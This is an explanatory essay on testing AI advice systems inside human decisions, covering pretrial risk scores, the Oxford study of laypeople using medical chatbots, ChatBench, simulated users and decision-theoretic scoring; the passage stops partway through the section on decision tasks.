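# Testing AI systems inside the human decisions they are meant to improve

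## From a model's output to a person's decision and its result

Many AI systems advise a person who then makes the decision, and when the stakes are high, a person usually makes the final decision. An American judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may receive a risk score computed from the defendant's age and criminal record. Someone at home with chest pain may ask a chatbot whether to call an ambulance. Advising a human is by far the most common way to use algorithms in decisions, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a paper on testing such advice in court.

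Developers mostly test these systems without a human decision-maker. They run the model on past cases with known answers and count how often it is right, which gives a stand-alone score. For risk scores, the usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random person who later reoffended above a random person who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites a range of 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools that American courts use before trial.

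Several steps separate such a score from a benefit to anyone. The model produces an output. A decision-maker sees it in some form, perhaps as a number or a coloured box, and chooses what to do. Then something happens to the decision subject, the person the choice is about. A patient who consults a chatbot is both decision-maker and decision subject, but often the decision subject never uses the system. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of patients whose doctor uses a language model to write clinical notes.

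An invented case shows how a gain in accuracy can disappear before it reaches patients. Suppose a clinic buys software that marks wrist fractures on X-rays. Out of every 100 patients with a fracture, the clinic's doctors working alone find 80. The software alone finds 92: 77 of the 80 that the doctors find, and 15 of the 20 that they miss. The clinic might hope to catch 15 more fractures, but the marks appear on a second screen, which the doctors open for only 9 of those 15 patients. In 5 of the 9, the doctors take the mark for a shadow and send the patient home. The other 4 get splints, but 3 of them were in enough pain that they would have come back two days later, got a splint then and healed just as well. So one patient in 100 ends up better off. The net gain falls to zero if a doctor also trusts the software when it misses one of the three fractures that only the doctors would have found,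 and sends that patient home to heal badly. The software's own accuracy is the same in either case, at 92 out of 100.

Real systems lose their gains in similar ways. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports that after Kentucky required risk scores in all pretrial release decisions in 2011, the rate of immediate release without money bail rose slightly, to 35 percent, and then fell back toward its old level. The tool had recommended such release for 90 percent of defendants. Across the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed, risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Gains can also be lost earlier, while people are talking with the AI, as Oxford researchers found when members of the public asked chatbots about medical symptoms.

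Medicine has had a version of this chain since 1991, when Fryback and Thornbury set out six levels of evidence for diagnostic imaging. The bottom two cover whether the technology works and how accurate it is on its own. The other four cover its effects on the doctor's diagnosis, on treatment, on the patient's health and on society's costs. *Beyond Accuracy*, a paper on tests for infectious disease, reports that Fryback and Thornbury considered every level necessary and none sufficient alone. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) sorted the published evidence for 173 AI products on the European market by these levels. By March 2023, 66 percent of the products had evidence from at least one peer-reviewed paper, but only 31 percent had any evidence above the accuracy level. Large trials in breast screening have been published since then, but the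 researchers say such trials remain rare elsewhere in radiology.

### Predictions and decisions

A prediction is a claim about the facts, for instance that this patient has a 30 percent chance of a fracture. Choosing what to do also requires a judgment of how good or bad each result would be. Suppose a doctor thinks a missed fracture does four times as much harm as a needless splint. If *p* is the chance of a fracture, she should apply a splint whenever *p* is above 20 percent (the point at which 4*p* exceeds 1 − *p*). A doctor who thinks the two harms are equal should apply one only when *p* is above 50 percent. At 30 percent, the first doctor should apply a splint and the second should not, even though they agree on the chance of a fracture. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about courts, where the level at which a risk counts as "high" is a value judgment that data cannot settle.

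A risk score may correct a person's estimate of the risk, but it may also lead them to give risk more weight relative to the other things they should consider. Earlier experiments compared only people's final decisions with and without a score, so they could not separate these two effects. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, separated them by modelling the decision as a function of the risk that the person perceived. Their 2,140 participants, all laypeople, made decisions about either pretrial release or government home improvement loans. The scores made participants' predictions more accurate. But in the loan setting they also made participants more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which cut the aid granted by 8.3 percent. In the pretrial setting, the scores made participants respond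 more strongly to increases in risk, and the racial gap in detention grew by 1.9 percent.

The experiment can't settle whether the extra caution was a mistake. That depends on how much good the loans do, and arguably the participants had been too generous before. But the experiment does show that better predictions can come with a change in priorities that nobody chose. Anyone who tested only the predictions would count the result as an improvement.

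A model can predict accurately and still harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects, so it treats only those predicted to live longest. The model bases its predictions on how fast the tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours do die sooner. But those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped, they die even sooner, and the model separates the two groups more cleanly than before. Anyone who monitored only its AUC would think the model was a success. Conversely, if doctors treat the people at highest predicted risk of a heart attack and the treatment works, the predictions will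 look less accurate.

### Three ways of deciding

Any evaluation of this kind draws on three arrangements, which *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) calls human-alone, human-with-AI and AI-alone. Which two to compare depends on what someone wants to know.

- **Human-with-AI against human-alone.** A hospital or court wants to know whether to give its staff the tool.
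- **AI-alone against human-alone.** Someone proposes to hand the decision over, for example by releasing every defendant with a low score automatically.
- **Human-with-AI against AI-alone.** The staff already have the tool, and the institution wants to know whether their departures from its advice do any good.

An answer to one of these questions doesn't carry over to the others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool may predict better than judges and still fail to improve their decisions when they receive its predictions as advice. Judges also work from different information than the tool does. They may notice remorse or a gang tattoo, which no database records, and they may be swayed by tiredness or a defendant's manner, neither of which should count.

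In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen measured all three arrangements on one prediction task. They showed each of 554 online workers 25 short profiles of real defendants from old court records and asked for the chance that each defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date if released. A randomly chosen part of the group also saw a risk tool's estimate. Each answer earned a score of 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if either event happened and 0 if not. People alone averaged 0.756, people with the tool 0.786 and the tool alone 0.807. The advice closed about three fifths of the gap between people alone and the tool alone, but people would have scored higher by copying the tool's estimates.

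The ranking supports only limited conclusions. Someone who answered 50 percent every time would have scored 0.75, hardly less than the unaided group. If the defendants in the experiment broke the terms about as often as those in the full records (29.8 percent), someone who answered 30 percent every time would have scored about 0.79, about the same as the people who had the tool. The participants also had little information that the tool lacked, since their profiles held its five inputs plus race and gender. A judge sees the defendant and usually knows more about the tool than the participants did. The participants made predictions and did not decide whether to release anyone, so a court choosing among the three arrangements would still need to compare the decisions made under each.

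### What would have happened otherwise

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a model in use is more like a new policy than a prediction problem, so evaluations should measure what happens with it and without it. This is difficult because each case happens only once, either with the model or without it.

Take a single patient at the invented clinic. There is a way her wrist would heal with a splint and a way it would heal without one. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes, and both are facts about her even though she will live through only one. Write them as *Y*(1) with the splint and *Y*(0) without. The doctor has two possible decisions as well: *D*(1), the one she would make if she saw the software's marks, and *D*(0), the one she would make if she didn't. The benefit of showing the marks for this patient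 is then

*Y*(*D*(1)) − *Y*(*D*(0)).

If the doctor would have done the same thing with or without the marks, the two terms are identical and the benefit is zero, however accurate the marks were. The benefit is also zero if the decision changes but the wrist would have healed equally well under either decision. Nobody can compute the expression for one patient, because only one of the two outcomes happens.

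The clinic can still estimate the average benefit over many patients by tossing a coin for each one to decide whether the doctor sees the software's marks. The toss doesn't depend on the patient's age, the shape of the fracture or anything else, so over many patients the two groups will be alike on average, even in respects that nobody recorded. The difference between their average results therefore estimates the average benefit, subject to chance error. With the losses described earlier, the two groups would have about the same results, and the clinic would learn that the software hadn't helped its patients on average. Comparing doctors who like the software with doctors who ignore it would be less reliable, because those who like it may be better doctors or may see easier cases.

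The coin determines only what the doctor sees. She still makes every decision, so this kind of test is possible even where the law requires a human to decide, as in a trial of bail advice in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael and colleagues add the condition that the advice must affect the person the decision is about only through the decision. A patient who hears that "the computer found a fracture" may rest her wrist whatever the doctor does, and the comparison would mix the effect of better decisions with the effect of hearing the finding.

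### Where this kind of testing came from

An early push in machine learning to grade evaluations by how close they are to real use came from research on interpretability, which tries to make a model's workings understandable to people. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that the field largely relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three grades of test. The least demanding involves no people. The researcher picks a formal stand-in for clarity, such as how few inputs a model uses, and measures that. A more demanding test gives people, often laypeople, a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. In the most demanding test, real users do the real job. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the system, or students use a homework-hint program and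 then sit an exam.

They accepted stand-in measures when human experiments had already validated that kind of model, when a method was too immature to try on people, or when such experiments would be unethical. But they wanted the grades of test linked, so that results on a stand-in would be evidence about performance in the real job. The same demand applies to advice in general. A stand-alone score comes from a test without people, so researchers have to find out, for each use, how well it tracks the quality of real decisions.

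Two years later, Green and Chen proposed the phrase "algorithm-in-the-loop" for settings like a courtroom, where the algorithm is there to help the judge. The phrase reverses the existing engineering term "human in the loop", which means a person who labels data or corrects errors so that the algorithm performs better. Green and Chen argued that the human's decision is the outcome to evaluate. Their own experiments tested laypeople on a simplified task, which is Doshi-Velez and Kim's middle grade, and they said that judges might behave differently.

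Later in 2019 Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, kept the model fixed and varied how they presented its estimates. Besides accuracy, they wanted people to be able to judge how good the advice was and rely on it accordingly, and to use it without racial or other bias. None of the presentations they tried met those two further demands, but accuracy did vary. In the pretrial task, participants who simply saw the tool's estimate scored 0.774 on the same scale as before. Those who first made their own estimate, then saw the tool's and could revise, scored 0.782. Those who saw the tool's estimate and then learned after each case what the defendant had done scored 0.751, about the same as people with no tool. These differences are small, but the gap between best and worst was as large as a 3.4 percent change in the tool's own performance would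 have produced. In a parallel task on loans, the figure was 4.3 percent. The poor result for feedback surprised the researchers. It seems that participants, on hearing that a defendant either had or had not broken the terms, began to answer 0 or 100 percent, and confident wrong answers lose the most points under a squared score.

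## Reproducing how people use the system

A judge receives a risk score as a finished number. Green and Chen could change how they displayed the score, but their participants could not change the score itself. With a chatbot, the user helps produce the advice. Someone with a headache decides which symptoms to mention, how to describe them, whether to answer the chatbot's questions, and when to stop. Two people with the same illness can therefore get different advice from the same model, and a person who gets good advice may not recognize it.

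Stand-alone tests skip all of this because the researcher gives the model a complete description of the case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this omission the "preformulation gap", because somebody has already turned the patient's experience into a tidy case before the test starts. Doctors do that work when they take a history, and much of diagnosis depends on it. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history agreed with the final diagnosis for 66 patients.

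Many people now consult a chatbot before deciding whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots, cites a 2026 poll in which 32 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

### The Oxford study

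Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested that decision in a randomized study at the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave each of 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten written scenarios to work through as if they were the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema with friends. The scenarios included details of lifestyle and medical history that had no bearing on the illness, so participants had to work out what mattered. Participants then chose between self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

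Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of the five options. Four more doctors, who did not know the intended answer, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers pooled those lists into an answer key. An answer about conditions counted as right if it named at least one condition in the key.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups talked to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers. The study therefore compares chatbots with people's usual sources, which is the comparison a health service would need before recommending a chatbot. It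 can't show how people would do with no help.

The models alone, given the full text of the scenarios, named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and picked the best service in 56.3 percent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and picked the best service in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, in Science News, reports a success rate of more than 40 percent for people who used search tools. The researchers found no significant difference in the choice of service between the control group and any chatbot group. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

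### Where the right answers were lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions. GPT-4o mentioned at least one in 65.7 percent of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0 percent and Command R+ in 73.2 percent. The average was about 26 percentage points lower than in the stand-alone test, and this drop occurred before anyone had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. Command R+ had the lowest stand-alone score of the three (90.8 percent, against 99.2 for Llama 3) and the highest rate in conversation, although the margins of error for the conversation rates overlap.

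To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user added symptoms later. One user with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully reply. The models also made mistakes. Two replies focused on a minor detail in the user's message (in one case "Saudi Arabia"), and in one conversation a model gave both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

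In the most alarming example, two people asked GPT-4o about symptoms of a bleed around the brain: a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one of them had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign of such a bleed. Bean and colleagues present the differing advice as inconsistency in the model. But a doctor would have asked how the headache started, so the problem may be less how the model weighed the symptoms than that it didn't ask about the missing one.

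Users also failed to report relevant conditions that the chatbots had mentioned. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations on average, but users reported one in fewer than 34.5 percent. Users therefore reported none in at least half of the conversations where a relevant condition came up. Choosing was not easy, because the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0 percent of these were in the answer key. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were in the key, so their selection was hardly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

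The scoring rule probably makes this drop look larger than it is. It required only one match and didn't penalize wrong guesses, so a user who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69 percent without understanding any of them. A model that answers the question directly may also list more conditions than a person would bother to write. The choice of service doesn't have this problem, because each case has one right answer. On that measure, the gap between the models alone and people using them was much smaller, 12 points or a little more. Llama 3 alone was right in 48.8 percent of cases, and its difference from its users was not statistically significant.

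The models' own advice therefore explains many of the poor choices of service. Someone who passed on every symptom and followed the advice exactly would still have chosen wrongly in more than 40 percent of cases. The headline contrast between 94.9 and 34.5 percent is about naming the illness, which matters to a patient mainly because it affects where they go for help.

### From exam questions to conversations

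Developers often cite scores on medical licensing exams as evidence that a model is ready to advise patients. Bean and colleagues checked whether such scores would have predicted their results. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of licensing exam questions, that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. For each of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, they compared the model's accuracy on the exam questions with its users' accuracy on the scenario. The model's accuracy was higher than its users' accuracy at choosing a service in 26 pairings and at naming conditions in all 30. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 percent on the scenario. Exam accuracy and user accuracy were largely uncorrelated across the pairings.

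This comparison changes two things at once, since the exam questions describe different patients from the scenarios. It also relies on few questions for some conditions, with only 6 on tinnitus and 10 on bleeding around the brain. A cleaner test would put the same question to the model alone, to a person alone, and to a person with the model.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer multiple-choice questions both alone and with a chatbot. The 396 questions came from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge and reasoning, and covered mathematics at three levels, conceptual physics and moral judgments. In the main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions unaided and nine more after talking to a chatbot that ran on either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to try each question themselves before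 consulting the chatbot, and the others could go to it directly. Including two pilot studies, the dataset contains 7,336 conversations.

The model's stand-alone score depended heavily on how the researchers asked for the answer. Many leaderboards make the model reply with a single letter. Scores from this format differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average, and they were often too low. GPT-4o got 49 percent on high school mathematics in this format and 85 percent when it could write out its reply freely. With free replies, the average difference fell to 10 points. The table's AI-alone scores come from free replies, and its human-with-AI scores come from participants who could go directly to the chatbot.

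| Percent correct | Human-alone | Human-with-AI | AI-alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | | | |
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 92 | 99 |
| High school mathematics | 41 | 70 | 85 |
| College mathematics | 28 | 52 | 73 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 84 | 97 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 79 | 72 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | |
| Elementary mathematics | 81 | 86 | 88 |
| High school mathematics | 45 | 62 | 64 |
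| College mathematics | 40 | 46 | 41 |
| Conceptual physics | 46 | 67 | 62 |
| Moral scenarios | 79 | 72 | 49 |

Unlike the Oxford participants, these people mostly gained from the chatbot. Those who first answered on their own then used it to correct 54 percent of their wrong answers, and changed only 10 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. Differences between the studies could explain this. Chang and colleagues forbade outside tools, so their unaided group had no help, whereas the Oxford control group could use the internet. Participants in Chang's study also saw the full question and four possible answers.

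The choice of model mattered less once people were involved. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B on its own, but its users scored only 9 points higher than Llama's, or 5 points higher if they had tried the question first. A company that chose between the two models using stand-alone scores would greatly overestimate how much its customers would gain from the stronger one. Stand-alone accuracy was also a poor guide to which questions people would get right with AI, with a correlation of about 0.45 across questions. If the two accuracies had come from the same distribution, sampling error alone would have left the correlation between 0.88 and 0.94.

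Only 34 percent of the conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user types in something close to the original question and submits the model's answer. Chang and colleagues examined questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 solo attempts but that a person using it got wrong. In 36 percent of those conversations, GPT-4o had given the right answer and the person had not used it. In the rest, GPT-4o had given a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the person had left out information or asked a related but different question. In the Oxford study, by contrast, the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition in at least half of the cases where the user failed to report one. Matching a reply to one of four printed options is easier than choosing among several unfamiliar diagnoses, so the stage at which the help fails may well depend on the form of the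 task.

Testing a system without its users can understate what it achieves as well as overstate it. On some questions, the model was right in fewer than one in ten attempts on its own, yet people using it reached the right answer. In nearly half of the conversations where this happened, the model gave the right answer when the person asked in their own words. In the others, the person chose correctly without getting the right answer from the model.

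### Simulated users

Human participants cost money and take weeks to recruit, and a developer may release a new version of the system before the study ends. Many researchers therefore replace each participant with a simulated user, a second language model instructed to play that person. They give this model the scenario and the task, let it write the first message to the chatbot, and pass messages between the two until the simulated user gives a final answer.

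Bean and colleagues repeated their own experiment in this way, with GPT-4o playing every patient. They based its instructions on an earlier system that they considered state of the art. They told it to act as if it had no medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages short and invent no new symptoms. It went through each scenario ten times with each of the three chatbots, for a total of 300 conversations.

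The simulated patients did better than the real ones, choosing the best service 57.3 percent of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time. The simulation also barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard, so an evaluator could not reliably correct its results by subtracting a constant. For each chatbot, the researchers fitted a line that predicted real users' accuracy on a scenario from simulated users' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point difference between scenarios in the simulation went with a ten-point difference among real people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a service and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per chatbot, these slopes are imprecise, but none is near 1.

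The simulated patients were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 pairings of scenario and chatbot, all ten runs chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one. Ten real people given the same scenario differ in what they notice, what they know and how much they trust a chatbot. An instruction to have no medical knowledge may also be hard for a language model to follow, because what it has learned can still influence which symptoms it mentions.

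Chang and colleagues had enough real conversations to train GPT-4o as a simulated user. They used the conversations from 60 percent of their questions to train it to write the next message, or choose the final answer, as a participant had done. On the remaining questions, the correlation between simulated and real accuracy was 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.65 for conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. Before training, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.39. The untrained simulated user made too few human mistakes and got perfect scores on far too many questions.

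Those gains look less impressive beside the model's free-reply score, which involves no user at all and had a correlation with real users' accuracy of 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama. The untrained simulated user had a lower correlation than this score. For Llama, the trained one's correlation was only 0.04 higher, though its average error was somewhat smaller (17 points against 20). Chang and colleagues also tested their simulated user with the same two chatbots and the same kinds of questions it had trained on. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether it can predict how people will use a new chatbot, which is what a developer would need.

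*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users write longer messages than real users, make fewer grammatical errors, disclose more information and are more easily satisfied, so chatbots look better than they should. The extra disclosure matters because people in the Oxford conversations left things out, and a simulated patient who volunteers every symptom does not reproduce that problem. The study suggests that training simulated users on real messages may help.

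The size of the mismatch depends on the model that plays the user. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones on coding and writing tasks. It sorted conversations into clusters of similar user behaviour and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them. The gap was large overall. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer to real coders than Llama 3.1 8B did, and a mixture of simulated users with complementary habits came closer than either alone. This fits the Oxford result, where one model under one set of instructions produced too little variety.

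A simulated user can also sound human without being useful for evaluation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) separates a behavioural gap, the difference in how simulated and real users talk and share information, from an evaluative gap, the difference between automatic grades and people's judgments of an interaction's success and quality. *AutoSim* (2026), a paper on conversational search, measures realism separately from whether simulated users rank competing systems in the same order as real users. Its realism test includes a classifier trained to tell real messages from simulated ones, and an AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance. This is a stricter test than comparing average message length or politeness, because developers can simply instruct the simulator to match those averages.

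Which of these properties an evaluator needs depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between two chatbots needs only the right ranking, which simulated users might provide even if they make both chatbots look better than they are. If the hospital is deciding whether to offer a chatbot at all, it needs to know how often patients will choose correctly. A simulation that overestimates this could lead it to approve a chatbot that doesn't help.

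*MedRoundsQA* (2026) defends simulated consultations as a cheap layer of testing before human studies, citing the Oxford result as evidence that models need testing in conversation. In its own test, models had to question simulated patients, some of whom had low health literacy or gave misleading answers. Physicians diagnosed 29 of 60 cases correctly on average, an accuracy about 22 percentage points higher than the AI's. The models tended to ask generic screening questions and stop too early. A developer can learn about such faults without recruiting anyone, and a chatbot that fails with a cooperative simulated patient is unlikely to do well with a real one. Passing a simulated test is much weaker evidence of how a chatbot will do with real patients. Reading the conversation as well as the diagnosis also helps, because *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*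 (2026) found that models sometimes gave the correct diagnosis without having gathered enough evidence for it.

### Choosing participants, interface and cases

The people in a test should resemble those who will use the system, in what they know as well as in age and sex. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without. On a case of a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3 percent and zero. Medical students know which findings are worth reporting and can judge whether a suggested disease fits, and the Oxford participants had trouble with both. The trials differ in other respects too, and greater expertise doesn't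 guarantee a greater gain. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which language models helped qualified physicians only marginally.

Crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, are the usual substitute for members of the public. Bean and colleagues selected theirs to match UK demographics and paid each £2.25. Chang and colleagues paid $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer, and a pilot suggested this bonus raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Neither payment closely reproduces the motive of someone who is ill. A frightened patient may read the chatbot's reply more carefully than a crowd worker, or may be too distressed to read it well, and an experiment with paid role-players can't show which.

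In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 people used the Fitbit app to describe their own symptoms to an experimental Google chatbot, which then listed possible diagnoses. Because these were real cases, the researchers had no correct diagnosis to compare with the chatbot's list for most participants. Only 1,228 reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and the researchers couldn't verify those reports. People who see a clinician may well differ from people who get better at home. The researchers looked for such differences and found only small ones in age, sex and type of illness, but they couldn't check the chatbot's diagnoses for participants who didn't report a clinician's diagnosis.

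With a written scenario, the doctors know the right answer, many people can face the same case, and bad advice harms nobody. But the illness is already described in the text, so participants can borrow its wording, which probably makes the task easier than real life. The task is also harder in one way, because a participant who gets a follow-up question can't press on a sore spot to answer it and has to rely on the text, which may not contain the answer. Scenarios also tend to leave out other people. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, in which researchers added a friend or relative who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this raised the odds of a changed recommendation (odds ratio 11.7), mostly towards less urgent care.

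The interface also affects the result. Chang and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, because a person with a question in mind normally has no text to paste. That is sensible when testing patients at home, but it would be wrong when testing students who paste in their homework. Bean and colleagues gave participants a plain chat window connected to each model, without the instructions and safeguards a company might add to a medical product. Their results therefore apply more directly to general-purpose chatbots than to a service built for patients.

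The *SymptomAI* experiment shows how much such instructions can matter. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five versions of the chatbot. One was instructed only to stay on medical topics, so the user led the conversation, as with most consumer chatbots. The other four interviewed the user, either with the standard questions doctors learn to ask when taking a history or with questions the chatbot chose itself. The interviewing versions were on average 27.57 percent more accurate, meaning that the correct diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. Accuracy was 77.5 percent for the versions with standard questions and 72.1 percent for those that chose their own, a difference that could be due to chance.

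Google has also tried a more structured interface for a different task. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial of agents that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The trial was offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app. Participants who used these agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask than those who used a chatbot with minimal instructions. Independent clinicians also rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive. Participants answered the survey right after the conversation, before their appointment, so it would take another study to find out whether they asked better questions or got better care.

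### Newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ all date from 2024, and the Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October of that year. Today's models are far more capable, so the result may no longer hold. Bean and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on performance. They expected later models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using those models would also do better.

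No published study appears to have repeated the Oxford experiment with the leading models of 2026 and scored what people decided. The available evidence covers parts of this process, including the quality of a model's advice when it works alone, which limited how well the Oxford participants chose a service. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a 2025 preprint, tested 16 of OpenAI's models ten times each on 45 written cases. The best, o1-mini, was right 78 percent of the time. Newer models were not better overall, although some reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, had become better at recognizing when people could look after themselves.

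Results from 2026 are mixed as well. *CARE-Bench* cites the ChatGPT Health evaluation, in which the service recommended too little urgency for 51.6 percent of clear emergencies and too much for 64.8 percent of cases that people could have managed at home. The format of the questions may explain some of these errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models from the GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 families on 17 scenarios. Their accuracy was 63.6 percent with exam-style instructions like those of the earlier evaluation, and 70.1 percent with messages written in the style of a patient. The researchers wrote those messages themselves, so the higher figure still doesn't account for real patients forgetting to mention symptoms.

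Of the steps in this chain, drawing out those symptoms shows the clearest progress. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning* found that larger models held up better in long consultations, and that models with stronger step-by-step reasoning gathered good evidence more reliably. But even the larger models diagnosed better from a full description than by asking questions. *SymptomAI* shows that good interview instructions can help even a fairly modest model, since its basic version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Breda and colleagues also asked clinicians to diagnose 517 of the cases from the transcripts. The chatbot's lists of diagnoses were more accurate than the clinicians', but the clinicians could not ask questions of their own, which is a real handicap for a doctor.

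The Oxford figures only partly support Breda and colleagues' view that the drop in that study came largely from users giving incomplete or mistaken information. If they are right, a chatbot that asks better questions should fix most of the drop. But only about 26 points were lost before a relevant condition came up in the conversation, and at least 34 more were lost afterwards, when people had to decide which suggestions to believe. Even allowing for the generous scoring of long lists, better questions would not fix that later loss unless the chatbot also explained clearly which possibility was most likely and what to do about it. *SymptomAI* scored the chatbot's diagnoses but did not record where users then went for help, so it can't show whether better questions would be enough.

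A trial in China comes closer to a replication. According to the registry entry for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 members of the public each read one of 48 short cases. They gave an unaided diagnosis and choice of care, then revised both after using either a search engine or a DeepSeek model (v3 or r1). Unlike the Oxford study, the trial measures how each person's answers change from their unaided ones, and it uses almost five times as many cases. The researchers also tested the models alone and 33 physicians on the same cases. The registry lists the trial as completed, but no results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

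One of its exclusion rules could bias the eventual comparison. The trial excludes people who finished in under 180 seconds in the search group, but under 360 seconds in the chatbot group. Someone who took four minutes would therefore be kept in the search group but excluded from the chatbot group. If hasty users make worse choices, removing more of them from the chatbot group would make the chatbot look more helpful than it is. Some difference in the limits is understandable because a chatbot conversation may take longer, but an analysis that keeps everyone would show how much the exclusions affect the result.

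## Defining the decision and what counts as a good one

The Oxford study marked each choice of service right or wrong, so a participant lost the same mark for staying at home with a bleed around the brain as for going to an emergency department with ringing ears. This scoring is good enough for comparing groups, but it is a poor guide to whether any one participant chose badly. Someone who calls an ambulance to be safe may be acting sensibly if an unnecessary trip does little harm compared with a missed emergency.

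*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) sets out what a researcher has to specify before concluding that people decided badly. It draws on statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty.

### The parts of a decision task

At the invented clinic, a doctor has to decide whether to splint a sore wrist. Her decision depends on whether the wrist is broken, which she doesn't know. Hullman and colleagues call this unknown fact the state. Before she learns anything about the patient, each possible state has a prior probability, such as a 25 percent chance of a fracture. She then receives a signal, which is any information that is more likely in one state than the other, such as the X-ray, the patient's age or the software's mark. Her possible actions are to splint or not, and each combination of action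 and state has a numerical payoff.

Together these determine the best action for each signal. Bayes' rule turns the prior into an updated probability,

P(fracture | signal) = P(fracture and signal) / P(signal),

and the best action is the one with the highest average payoff at that probability.

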